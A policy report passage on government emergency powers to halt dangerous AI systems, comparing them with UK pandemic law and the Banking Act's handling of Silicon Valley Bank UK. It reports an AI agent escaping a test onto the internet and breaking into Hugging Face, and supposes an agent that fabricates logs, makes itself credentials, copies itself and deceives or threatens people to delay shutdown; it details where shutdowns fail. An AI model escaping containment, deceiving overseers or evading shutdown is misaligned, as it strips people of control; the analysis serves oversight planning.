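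Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would have to argue in a "national security case" that a model poses no unacceptable danger before releasing it, and report any later event that weakened one of the case's claims. An agent's escape from a closed test onto the internet would probably have to be reported. But the proposal covers publicly deployed systems, and the model that drove most of the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research only. California's rules might not have required a report either, because they count a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

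Authorities should order a company to preserve evidence when they send it their first questions. Companies routinely overwrite logs, and switching a computer off erases its working memory, which may hold the only record of what an AI agent was doing. The order should also cover the model's weights, because investigators may need to run the model again in a sealed environment to learn how it behaved. Stored weights could be stolen, so the order should require the company to keep them offline.

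### What a developer can switch off

A developer that runs its own model can act quickly and fairly precisely. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the passwords and access tokens the agent was using. In an example from TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*, the switch disables a financial agent that is misrouting payments and cuts its connections to other software until staff restore the last configuration known to work.

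Disabling a capability, as Anthropic did when it cut off web access for its own evaluations, affects more people but leaves the model useful. It works well when the harm depends on one tool, such as a browser, because a developer can remove a model's internet connection in minutes. It works badly when the harm comes from the model's general skills. A developer cannot quickly remove a model's knowledge of how to attack a server, and would have to rely on filters that refuse certain requests. Such filters can also block defenders, as they did at Hugging Face.

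Throttling, which means slowing or rationing a model's use, helps against harms that require heavy use of a model. If an agent needs a day to try a million stolen passwords, cutting its rate by 90% makes the job take ten days, which gives defenders nine extra days. Throttling does little against someone who needs a single answer, such as a missing step in making a pathogen. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) notes that the AI Kill Switch Act includes throttling along with suspension and shutdown.

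Putting an earlier model back into service is probably the most underrated measure on the list. Customers keep a working product, and the developer already knows how the older model behaves. However, software adjusted to the newer model may fail in unexpected ways, and the earlier model may share the fault. Keeping the old version ready to run also takes expensive chips, so a government that wants this option has to require developers to maintain it in advance.

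Stopping a model altogether means shutting down the developer's internal copies as well as withdrawing it from the public. In July, an order that only closed public access would have left OpenAI's agents running. To stop a model, somebody has to find every copy, including saved versions and models derived from the original, which took OpenAI about ten days.

OpenAI's responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, and the company wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems, Axios reports. On 27 June, staff had instead needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A minister could also make pausing the default, by issuing a direction that requires a pause until the company shows that the alarm was false.

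### Data centres and networks

If the developer will not or cannot act, the next people to call are the computers' owners. A data centre operator can disconnect one customer's machines, or the whole site if it cannot tell which machines matter. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists finer controls, including kill switches on the chips and limits on the links between them. Large models usually run across many chips that constantly exchange results, so cutting those links stops the model without shutting off the power. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid authorisation, which a government could withdraw. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank thought they would need better protection against determined attackers. The scheme also works only if all the most advanced chips have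 the technology.

Limiting a site's outgoing network traffic can also delay the removal of a model's weights, if no copy has left yet. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A copy could leave the site in about two and a quarter hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would take just over nine days if the operator capped all outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second. The cap would slow every other large transfer from the site, but ordinary text answers use so little data that many customers might barely notice.

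Cutting a site off completely against its operator's wishes is harder, because it means reaching many private companies, including internet carriers and exchanges, and a single missed path can defeat the effort (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). Their paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describes the existing legal powers for this as ill-suited, untested or both. The most extreme option is a worldwide internet shutdown, which Vermeer (2025) considered for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* as a response to a rogue system that had already spread around the globe. He found that it would disrupt essential services and would probably not be fully effective.

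### Why cutting the power might not work

Colgan and colleagues place cutting the power last of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and causes the greatest losses, although it sounds like the one measure that no software can resist. They argue that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. They focus more on a moderately dangerous system that is running at an identifiable location and that its developer cannot shut down.

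In one example, a medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, demands payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs. The original model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so a direction to the developer would be useless. The firm does have control, but its own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

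If no private company voluntarily shuts down a rogue AI agent in the United States, the realistic option is to go to court. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that this could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues identify five problems that could undermine a shutdown order, including trouble physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so there are many more buildings to search, and they are smaller and less conspicuous.

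Data centre owners have spent heavily to keep their machines running when grid power fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia has had at least three such events since 2024. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line out of service, and nearby data centres disconnected from the grid without warning. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that about 3,800 megawatts of demand, nearly 4% of the total on its network, moved to backup supply. It also reports two earlier events of about 1,500 megawatts each, in July 2024 and February 2025.

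According to the American Public Power Association, the data centres' own protective equipment took them off the grid in the 2024 event, and the utility disconnected none of them. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* reports that they did not return to the grid for hours. In both 2024 and 2026, the sudden drop in demand also raised the voltage for everyone else, and operators had to bring it down. A government that cut off several large sites at once could cause the same problem.

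A minister who cuts a data centre's grid power would also need to order the operator to turn off its backup generators, because the operator can keep refuelling them. An operator willing to obey that order could have turned off the servers instead, so cutting the power helps mainly when the operator refuses or cannot be reached. Some new sites may never connect to the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site in West Texas, and that Microsoft and the oil company Chevron are developing an off-grid site of roughly 2 gigawatts nearby.

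During the heatwaves of July 2026, the US Department of Energy used emergency law to let transmission companies curtail supply to large data centres as a last resort, according to ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in part of the area served by the grid operator PJM. The purpose was to avoid household blackouts rather than to stop AI systems, and the order applied to sites with backup generation, so the computers were expected to stay on. PJM has said that it has no authority of its own to curtail data centres, according to a Reuters report quoted by Slashdot.

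Delay may be a bigger obstacle than any of this. Colgan and colleagues warn that people may not agree quickly enough that a system is out of control, and that a capable system could prolong the argument by deceiving or threatening them. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Participants in the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* wanted governments to agree such thresholds beforehand. China at least has a template for responding. Its emergency law divides the work into preparation, early warning, response and recovery, and a national standards committee has applied these phases to AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

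### Downloaded copies, foreign servers and dependent customers

No order can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The developer cannot turn off the copies, which may be on thousands of machines whose owners have removed the safeguards. A government can still order hosting platforms to take the files down and cloud companies to stop running the model, which slows its spread and makes it harder to use on a large scale. These orders cannot stop someone running the model on privately owned chips. Downloadable models also make orders against other models less effective, because a criminal who loses access to a commercial service can switch to a downloadable one. Defenders can do the same, as Hugging Face's staff did.

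A company with a local office usually has reason to obey a direction wherever its servers are, but if an agent has rented machines abroad under a false name, the minister depends on another government. Chatham House suggests that a United Nations technology office could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which would avoid negotiating a treaty during a crisis. Even between companies in one country, finding the right person and persuading them to shut a system down could take hours or days, according to the campaign group ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*.

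The public may also depend on the model. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), argues that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure faster than anyone is building safeguards. If a hospital uses a model to sort scans, or a utility uses one to schedule repairs, a shutdown could hurt people who have nothing to do with the incident. Exempting hospitals and utilities may be hard, because many hospitals would buy the model inside another company's software. The developer would then see only the software company's account, which may also serve hundreds of other businesses.

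The same difficulty arises with any order aimed at one group of users. A developer may not know its customers' nationality or profession, and users can disguise where they are connecting from. If the company cannot separate the group in time, it can comply only by cutting off all users. After the US order of June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide. A narrowly worded order can therefore have very broad effects, so a minister applying a proportionality test should ask the company how it would comply before signing the order.

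### Choosing a measure for two attacks

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest four questions for matching a measure to an incident. Where is the incident coming from? What is the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt it? Who owns that control, and how can the government contact them? How will anyone verify that the measure worked?

Suppose that criminals are using a public model to break into water companies. The developer has traced the attacks to 60 accounts through its logs, and it can suspend those accounts with almost no disruption to anyone else. But the criminals need only two hours to open a new batch, and the developer needs six hours to detect it. The criminals would still be active for six hours in every eight, so suspension alone is inadequate.

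The minister could also make new accounts wait three days before they can use the model's hacking-related abilities. Each cycle would then last 80 hours, and the criminals would be active for six of them, or 7.5% of the time. The wait would affect only new customers who want those abilities, and existing customers, including any hospitals, would notice no change. This would probably be enough for most attacks.

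If the criminals have a stock of older accounts, the wait will not stop them. The next step would be to disable the model's hacking-related abilities for everyone except security teams that the developer has checked. Withdrawing the model would be excessive unless this also failed. The government can verify the result by asking the water companies whether the attacks have stopped and having outside experts check the developer's logs for signs that the criminals have returned under other names.

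In the second case, the same attacks come from an agent running on hardware that nobody has identified. The government has no one to send a shutdown order to, so the first steps fall to the water companies under attack. They can replace stolen passwords, block the addresses the attacks come from and take vulnerable equipment off the internet. Meanwhile, the minister orders model developers and cloud companies to preserve their logs and search them for those addresses.

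The order needed to stop an AI agent depends on where its model runs. Many agents consist of a small program that sends every decision to a model hosted by its developer. The developer can stop such an agent by closing its account, even if nobody ever finds the machine that runs the program. If the agent has its own copy of the model's weights, somebody has to find that copy. If the search leads to a shared data centre, the least disruptive adequate order is for the operator to disconnect the servers of the customer running the agent from the network but leave them switched on. Investigators can then copy the servers' memory, and other customers can keep working.

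If the search finds nothing or leads abroad, the minister can only rely on the victims' defences, narrow network blocks and a request to a foreign government. The minister would face pressure to shut down every capable model as a precaution. Doing so could deprive the water companies' security staff of tools they were using, and it would not stop an agent running on a stolen or downloaded copy.

Verification is harder in this second case because an agent that shows no activity may have stopped or moved elsewhere. Even OpenAI, searching its own systems, at first missed a saved version of its research model. A direction to stop a model should therefore require the owner to list every copy, and should stay in force until somebody outside the company has checked the list.

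## Public health emergencies and the coronavirus regulations of 2020

The response to the coronavirus pandemic is probably the best-documented use of emergency powers in modern Britain. Ministers used a 1984 statute to confine England's population to their homes, the Court of Appeal ruled on whether the statute allowed this, and a public inquiry later estimated how many lives an earlier decision would have saved.

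### How the 1984 Act works

Parliament added the present emergency powers to the *Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984* in 2008, replacing nineteenth-century rules. Magistrates deal with particular people, objects and buildings, while ministers can make regulations for the whole country.

A magistrate can make an order when a local council applies for one. The magistrate must be satisfied that a person is or may be infected, that the disease could seriously harm human health, that the person might infect others, and that the order is necessary to reduce that risk. The order can require the person to have a medical examination, stay in hospital, go into quarantine or stop working, among other things. Magistrates can also close a building or have an infected object destroyed. Detention and quarantine last at most 28 days at a time, and the person can ask a magistrate to end them sooner.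 The first condition requires only that the person may be infected, so a magistrate can find it met while thinking infection unlikely.

Section 45C lets a minister make regulations to prevent, control or respond to the spread of infection or contamination. The regulations can impose restrictions in response to a threat to public health, but section 45D allows a restriction only if the minister considers it proportionate. The regulations cannot require anyone to have medical treatment, including vaccination, and they cannot create an offence punishable by prison.

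Section 45D also contains the Act's best-known condition, a "serious and imminent threat to public health", which must be met before a minister can let officials decide, case by case, to impose measures from the magistrates' list on particular people. The condition does not cover restrictions that the regulations themselves place on everyone. In principle, the Act therefore requires more before an official can order one person to stay off work than before a minister can tell the whole country to stay at home. There is some logic to this, because an official's decision singles somebody out and Parliament never votes on it. Anyone who borrows the phrase for an AI law should check which powers it would restrict.

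Both Houses of Parliament must normally approve a draft before regulations that significantly affect people's rights can take effect. Under the urgent procedure in section 45R, regulations take effect at once if the minister declares that they consider the matter too urgent to wait, but lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them. Days when Parliament is on a break of more than four days do not count towards the 28. Parliament can approve or reject the regulations but cannot amend them. Even if it rejects them, anything officials have already done under them remains valid, and the minister can make new ones.

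### February and March 2020

| Date | What happened | Legal effect in England |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency | None |
| 10 February | The health secretary made the first coronavirus regulations | Officials could detain and test people who might be infected |
| 16 March | The government advised people to avoid non-essential contact | None |
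| 21 March | Regulations closed pubs and restaurants | Businesses had to comply |
| 23 March | The prime minister announced a lockdown | None |
| 25 March | The Coronavirus Act became law | Officials could direct individuals on suspicion |
| 26 March | The health secretary made the lockdown regulations | Nobody could leave home without a reasonable excuse |
| 4 May | The House of Commons voted on the lockdown regulations | They remained in force |

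The health secretary, Matt Hancock, used the urgent procedure for the first regulations, *The Health Protection (Coronavirus) Regulations 2020*, which took effect as soon as he made them. He declared a serious and imminent threat the same day. Officials could then isolate a person if they had reasonable grounds to believe the person was, or might be, infected and could infect others.

The government had also begun work on a new statute. Heather Hallett's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on how the four governments made their decisions, traces its history. Officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic after an exercise in 2016. On 18 February the government's emergency committee assumed that it would not need the new law before the end of March. That fitted some forecasts of when infections would peak, but Hallett found that the committee had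 underestimated how early ministers would have to intervene to slow the growth in infections. The bill then went through both Houses in three sitting days.

The resulting Coronavirus Act contained no specific lockdown power, and it was still a bill when ministers decided on the lockdown. They therefore used the 1984 Act, as they had already decided against using Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act. The lockdown regulations came into force at 1 pm on 26 March, almost three days after Boris Johnson had told people on television that they must stay at home. The regulations would expire after six months, and the health secretary had to review them every 21 days and lift any restriction that was no longer necessary.

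The Coronavirus Act lowered the test for action against individuals. A public health officer needed only reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was or might be infected and could infect others. The officer could then direct the person to go somewhere for a test and keep them there for up to 48 hours, if that was necessary and proportionate. Longer restrictions, such as 14 days of isolation, required a further assessment, and the person could appeal to a magistrate. These powers were available only if the health secretary had declared a serious and imminent threat to public health.

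Police still misused the Act. By mid-May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service had reviewed the first 44 charges under it and found all of them wrong, because there was no evidence that they involved potentially infectious people. The officers had confused the Act's power over people who might be infected with the lockdown rules that applied to everybody.

### Two courts and two old health laws

Simon Dolan, a businessman living in Monaco who owned companies in Britain, challenged the lockdown regulations together with an employee and a school pupil. He argued that the 1984 Act let ministers restrict only individuals and groups, as a magistrate could, not an entire population. He also called the lockdown irrational and a breach of human rights.

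The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge on 1 December 2020. In *R (Dolan and others) v SSHSC and another*, Burnett, King and Singh (2020) held that the opening words of section 45C "could not be broader" and that the examples that follow did not narrow them. Parliament had rewritten the law in 2008 so that ministers could respond to a modern epidemic such as SARS, and powers that applied to only one person at a time would have been useless for that. The Act also bars regulations from directly imposing four of the measures on the magistrates' list, including quarantine, which implied that regulations could impose the others.

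The claims of irrationality and human rights breaches also failed. The government had repealed the regulations by then, so the judges considered these claims academic, but they addressed them briefly. They thought weighing health against the economy and education was a political judgement. In their view, the duty to stay at home had too many exceptions to count as detention, and the interference with family life was clearly justified. They also gave the government's judgement more weight because Parliament had approved the regulations, although it had done so weeks after they took effect.

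In the United States, the Supreme Court read a 1944 health law much more narrowly. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, banned landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent, reasoning that evicted people would move in with others and spread the virus. It relied on the 1944 law, which lets it make regulations it judges necessary to stop disease spreading between states. The law then lists inspection, fumigation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected animals and "other measures".

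Congress extended the ban once, by a month, and the CDC then kept extending it alone. In June 2021 the Supreme Court left it in place by one vote, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in the majority, warned that any further extension would need new legislation. Congress passed none, and the CDC issued a slightly narrower ban on 3 August. On 26 August, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the court voted six to three to let evictions resume. The majority said that the listed measures all dealt directly with the disease, while evictions affected its spread only indirectly. It also expected Congress to speak clearly if it wanted an agency to have a power of such economic and political importance. The three dissenters thought that the statute's wording probably covered the ban and that the court should not have decided so hastily.

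Both statutes had broad opening words followed by examples, and the two courts disagreed about whether the examples limited those opening words. But the British government also had the stronger case, because the relevant parts of its statute were only twelve years old, Parliament had voted for its measures, and those measures resembled the listed examples. A drafter who wants an AI power to survive in court should therefore name the strongest measures, such as stopping a model entirely, rather than rely on a phrase like "other measures".

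### What a week's delay cost

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, on 16 March 2020. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July.

The estimate comes from researchers at Imperial College London, who fitted a model of the epidemic to regional data such as hospital admissions, deaths and antibody surveys. They used it to estimate how fast the virus was spreading on each date, then ran the model again with the lockdown a week earlier. In the second run, first-wave deaths fell from about 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400). Locking down a week earlier could therefore have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

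If infections double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by 2^(*t*/*d*). In mid-March infections were doubling about every three and a half days, so a week's delay would have multiplied them by four. The modelled effect was smaller, closer to a doubling, probably because many people had already reduced their contacts after the advice of 16 March.

One objection to the estimate is that if people were already choosing to stay at home, some of the fall in infections attributed to the lockdown would have happened without it. In 2021 Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, inferred from the dates of deaths that infections had probably started to fall before the lockdown began. The estimate also stops at 1 July, but an earlier lockdown would have left more people without immunity, some of whom might have died in the second wave instead. UnHerd (2025) complained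 that the Inquiry had been unwilling to consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths at all.

The Inquiry rejected the criticism that it was wrong to impose a lockdown on 23 March. But it found that earlier advice on isolation and social distancing might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The evidence for acting early is therefore stronger than the evidence for compulsion. In OpenAI's case, the equivalent of that early advice would have been to pause the test when the alert arrived on 27 June 2026, which would have needed no emergency power.

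### Laws that Parliament saw afterwards

Ministers kept using the urgent procedure long after the first emergency. Hallett reports that the UK government laid 582 sets of coronavirus regulations before Parliament by March 2022, and that 118 of them took effect before any vote. Some were plainly not urgent. On 11 May 2020 the government advised people to wear face coverings, but it did not make them compulsory on public transport until 15 June, and it still used the urgent procedure to do so. It used the procedure again in September to impose the duty to self-isolate, after months of public discussion.

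The speed also led to mistakes. Ministers amended England's rules on international travel 57 times, and prosecutors sometimes charged people under versions that no longer applied. The police once received new regulations 16 minutes before they came into force. Johnson's television address was also stricter than the law. It listed four reasons for leaving home, while the regulations allowed any reasonable excuse and gave a longer list of examples.

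The Coronavirus Act had better safeguards on paper. Most of it expired after two years, ministers had to report on it every two months, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep it. But MPs could not reject individual powers in these votes, which a committee of MPs criticised as "take it or leave it", according to Scottish Legal News' *Parliament not given enough of a say on Covid laws, conclude MPs*.

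Hallett recommended that Parliament should normally approve such regulations before they take effect. She also recommended that regulations made under the urgent procedure should expire, typically within two months, and that ministers should report every two months on how they have used their powers. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (March 2026) agreed that expiry dates and reports can be useful, but said that the government of the day should choose the procedure case by case. Use of the urgent procedure would therefore still depend on a minister's opinion, as it did in 2020. The procedure also matters in court, since the judges in *Dolan* gave the government more leeway partly because Parliament had approved its decision.

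### The World Health Organization's alarms

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every state, a government that detects an outbreak must assess it against four criteria: a serious effect on public health, an unusual or unexpected event, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the outbreak meets at least two, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment.

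The WHO's director-general, after hearing from an expert committee, can then declare a public health emergency of international concern. This requires an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries and may need a coordinated response. In January 2020 the committee met for two days and split over whether to recommend a declaration. It suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert, because the director-general could only declare an emergency or not declare one. He declared the emergency a week later, when there were 98 cases outside China. He called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, but the word then had no legal meaning in the regulations.

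Amendments that took effect in September 2025 gave it one by adding a "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that also meets four conditions:

- It is spreading widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
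- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action across government and society.

A high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, so the director-general does not have to wait until hospitals are full. The experts in 2020 had wanted a level below the existing one, but the new level is above it.

Neither declaration gives the WHO power to close a border or impose a lockdown, and governments can ignore its recommendations. England's lockdown came 53 days after the January 2020 declaration. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. That would be an awkward precedent for any similar treaty on AI, since many leading AI companies are American.

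### Which features carry over to AI

The 1984 Act could not be used against an AI system. Its powers concern infection and contamination that could harm human health, and even on the generous reading in *Dolan*, those words would not cover a computer program. Emergency powers over AI need their own statute, but some features of disease law would suit them.

The case for letting orders bind before anyone approves them is at least as strong for AI. England waited about three days for its lockdown regulations after the prime minister announced them. If a hypothetical escaped agent doubled its number of running copies every six hours, a three-day delay would allow twelve doublings, or a 4,096-fold increase, provided the agent could find enough computers. The coronavirus, doubling every three and a half days, would have needed six weeks to grow as much. A shortage of suitable chips would probably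 slow a large model much sooner.

The Coronavirus Act's treatment of individuals may be the most useful template. Once a minister had made a declaration, the Act set a low threshold for restricting someone briefly, and the restriction was used to get better evidence. A minister could similarly pause a suspect AI model for 48 hours while outside experts examined it, and would need stronger grounds to keep it offline. However, a laboratory could usually tell within a day or two whether someone had the virus, while there is no agreed test that shows an AI model to be safe, so experts who found nothing in 48 hours might have missed the problem.

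There are also no counts of AI agents acting against their operators' intentions, as there are of cases, admissions and deaths in an epidemic. Even with those counts, British officials realised only around 13 March 2020 that true infections were several times higher than they had thought. A numerical trigger for AI would therefore be arbitrary, and a later inquiry would struggle to estimate how much harm a delay had caused. The WHO's four questions are easier to copy, because officials can answer them without precise figures. For AI, officials might ask whether a system had escaped its intended environment, whether it had affected another organisation, whether its developer could stop it and whether it could still spread.

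Lockdown regulations are mostly a poor template for AI emergency powers. Ministers had to restrict some 56 million people in England because anyone could pass on the virus, and they relied on most people to comply. Only a few companies run frontier models, so a minister could issue a direction to the relevant company. Pausing a single model would also usually cost far less than closing a country's shops, so early action would be easier to justify. Models that anyone can download are the exception, because a government would again need general rules that it could not fully enforce.

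Imperfect compliance matters much more with AI than with a disease. If each infected person would normally infect three others, cutting contacts by 70% reduces that to 0.9, and the epidemic shrinks even though many people ignore the rules. Copies of an AI model do not die out in this way, and a single missed copy could be enough for the problem to start again. If investigators are looking for 20 copies and have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is about 36%.

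The 28-day limit is also too long for an order against one company. OpenAI's last shutdown, on 29 July 2026, came 18 days after the break-in began, so Parliament might not have voted until the emergency was over. Days in recess do not count, so regulations made at the start of a six-week summer break could run for ten weeks without a vote. A judge could review a direction within a few days, as magistrates do when a restaurant is closed in an emergency. Parliament could then vote on any power the government wanted to keep for longer.

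## Bank failures and financial stability powers

A minister might want to take control of a single AI company within days while its customers keep their service. Banking law already lets officials do something close to this with a bank, and the Bank of England did so in March 2023 with the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies.

### Why banks have their own insolvency rules

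Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at once, and lend most of the money out for years. Suppose a bank owes depositors £100 million and has £10 million in cash and £95 million in loans. It is solvent, but if everyone wants their money today and the bank can sell its loans for only 80% of their value, it raises £76 million and runs out after paying £86 million. The last customers in the queue get nothing, so even a customer who thinks the bank is sound has good reason to withdraw before the others. Sam Woods, the head of Britain's bank supervisor, told MPs that customers can now move money in about the time it took him to answer a question.

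Ordinary insolvency would make the damage from a bank failure worse. An administrator usually freezes a failed company's assets and pays its creditors over months or years. A furniture shop's customers can buy elsewhere in the meantime, but a bank's business customers cannot pay wages, and people with money in similar banks start to withdraw it.

When the mortgage lender Northern Rock suffered a run in 2007, the British government could only let a bank fail or rescue it with public money, as Dave Ramsden, who then worked at the Treasury, recalls in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). In 2008 Parliament gave the Treasury temporary powers over failing banks. Their expiry date gave Parliament a deadline for writing a better law. The powers lapsed on 21 February 2009, and the main parts of a permanent law took effect the same day, according to CMS's *The Banking Act 2009* (2009).

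### The Banking Act 2009, step by step

The Act governs resolution, the process by which authorities take over a failing bank and keep its essential services running. Section 7, headed *Exercise of powers*, sets four conditions, all of which must be met.

| Condition | Who must be satisfied | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bank is failing or likely to fail | Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the bank supervisor | Bank of England |
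| 2. No other action is reasonably likely to prevent the failure | Bank of England | PRA, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Treasury |
| 3. Using the power is necessary in the public interest, judged by the Act's objectives | Bank of England | The same three |
| 4. Winding the bank up would not meet those objectives as well | Bank of England | The same three |

The "satisfied" test requires only an opinion, but two bodies must be satisfied and others have a say. The two bodies are less independent of each other than they look, because the PRA is part of the Bank of England.

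Under the first condition, a bank counts as failing if it cannot pay its debts, if it owes more than it owns, or if either will be true in the near future. It also counts as failing if it falls far enough short of its licence conditions or needs extraordinary public support. The PRA must ignore any emergency help the bank has already had from the Treasury or the Bank of England, so a government cannot postpone the finding by lending the bank money.

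Griffith (2023), in *Silicon Valley Bank UK*, a Treasury minister's letter to MPs, lists seven objectives of equal rank, including continuity of banking services, financial stability, public confidence and the protection of public funds. The authorities can then choose among five stabilisation options:

- Sell the bank to a private buyer.
- Move its business to a bridge bank, a temporary company that the Bank of England owns.
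- Move assets to a separate company that sells them gradually, alongside one of the other options.
- Make shareholders and lenders absorb the losses by cancelling shares and reducing debts or turning them into shares, which is known as a bail-in.
- Take the bank into temporary public ownership.

Only the Treasury can take a bank into public ownership. It must also be satisfied that this is necessary to reduce a serious threat to the financial system, or that the public interest requires it after the state has put money into the bank. If the first two conditions hold but the others do not, the Bank of England can ask a court to put the bank into a special insolvency procedure that pays insured depositors quickly.

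A bank resolution must not leave any creditor worse off than an insolvency would have. After the resolution, an independent valuer estimates what each creditor and shareholder would have received in an insolvency, and anyone who got less can claim the difference. The authorities can therefore act before compensation is settled. The same rule would be hard to apply to an AI model, because the valuer would have to estimate the value of a model that might have been too dangerous to sell.

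### Silicon Valley Bank UK, 8 to 13 March 2023

The parent bank in California had bought long-dated bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Its British subsidiary, SVB UK, was a separate company with about £12 billion of assets, and most of its customers were technology and life sciences businesses. Bailey (2023), the Bank of England's governor, gave MPs the deposit figures in this timetable. The other details come from his evidence to the Treasury Committee and the Bank's *Report under section 79A of the Banking Act 2009* (2024).

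| UK time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March | The parent announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on selling bonds |
| Thursday, close | SVB UK held £9.6 billion of deposits and met its regulatory requirements |
| Friday, 9am | Deposits were down to £9.2 billion; British supervisors spoke to their US counterparts that morning |
| Friday, 1.30pm | Deposits were down to £7.9 billion |
| Friday, 2.15pm | US authorities told the PRA that they had decided to put the parent into receivership |
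| Friday, about 5pm | US authorities announced the parent's closure |
| Friday, close | Deposits were down to £6.7 billion |
| Friday, 11pm | The Bank of England announced that it intended to put SVB UK into insolvency |
| Saturday, late | SVB UK opened its records to possible buyers |
| Sunday, 7 to 8pm | HSBC was the only credible bidder left |
| Monday, about 4am | The Bank of England could count on a sale for the first time |
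| Monday, 7am | HSBC became the owner, for £1 |

SVB UK met every withdrawal request on Friday but lost 30% of its deposits. It was left with £335 million in cash and £2.7 billion in securities, barely enough for a second day of withdrawals at the same rate even if it could have sold all the securities immediately. It also relied on its failing parent company for its payment systems. On paper it was still worth £1.4 billion, so if the law had required proof of insolvency, the authorities would have had to wait for more damage.

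The Bank of England had always planned to put SVB UK into insolvency, because it was small and no critical part of the financial system depended on it. On Friday night, the Bank of England (2023) said that SVB UK would stop making payments and taking deposits in the meantime, but left room to change the plan if "meaningful further information" appeared. Bailey told MPs that the announcement in effect put SVB UK up for sale. Officials kept preparing the insolvency until 4am on Monday, because a buyer could have pulled out at any moment.

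In an insolvency, the deposit insurance scheme would have paid out within seven days, but it covered only £306 million, or 4.6%, of the deposits. Bailey thought the other customers had a very reasonable chance of getting all their money back eventually, but many of them had wages to pay before then.

HSBC would buy SVB UK only if it was given exemptions from the British law that separates large banks' everyday banking from their riskier business. The Banking Act lets the Treasury change the law to make a resolution work, so on the Monday it made an order allowing HSBC's everyday bank to lend freely to its new subsidiary. The government later made a wider exemption for SVB UK permanent. One MP objected that the next buyer of a failing bank would ask for the same treatment, and Woods accepted that the authorities might have to consider it.

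The sale wiped out the US parent's shares in the bank and £355 million of the bank's loss-absorbing debt, all of which the parent held. An independent valuation later confirmed that the debt holders would have received nothing in an insolvency. The resolution cost the Bank of England £411,000 in professional fees and used no public money.

The rescue took about 65 hours from the 2.15pm call, but preparation had started in 2020, when the PRA judged that the British business would soon be too big to remain a branch of the American bank. It became a separate company, with its own capital, in July 2022. Bailey told MPs that a branch would have been much harder to deal with. The authorities were also lucky that the bank had real capital, the buyer was very rich and the failure came on a Friday.

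### Requirements with immediate effect

British financial regulators can also restrict a firm long before it fails. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the PRA and FCA can change a firm's permission to do business or impose requirements on it. Under section 55Y, these measures can take effect immediately only if the regulator "reasonably considers" that necessary. The firm gets written reasons and a chance to respond, and can take the matter to a tribunal.

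The word "reasonably" means that the FCA's honest opinion is not enough, but it applies to the urgency of the order rather than to how likely the harm is. The grounds for the order are broad, since the FCA can act if a firm is likely to fall short of its licence conditions or if acting is desirable to advance one of the FCA's objectives.

The FCA's *SUP 6B Variation and cancellation of permission and imposition of requirements* explains how the regulator uses this freedom. The FCA reaches agreement with the firm in the vast majority of cases. Otherwise, it can order the firm to stop taking new business, stop holding clients' money or leave its assets where they are. It considers how the order would affect customers, whether the firm found the problem through its normal checks or by chance, and how promptly the firm reported it.

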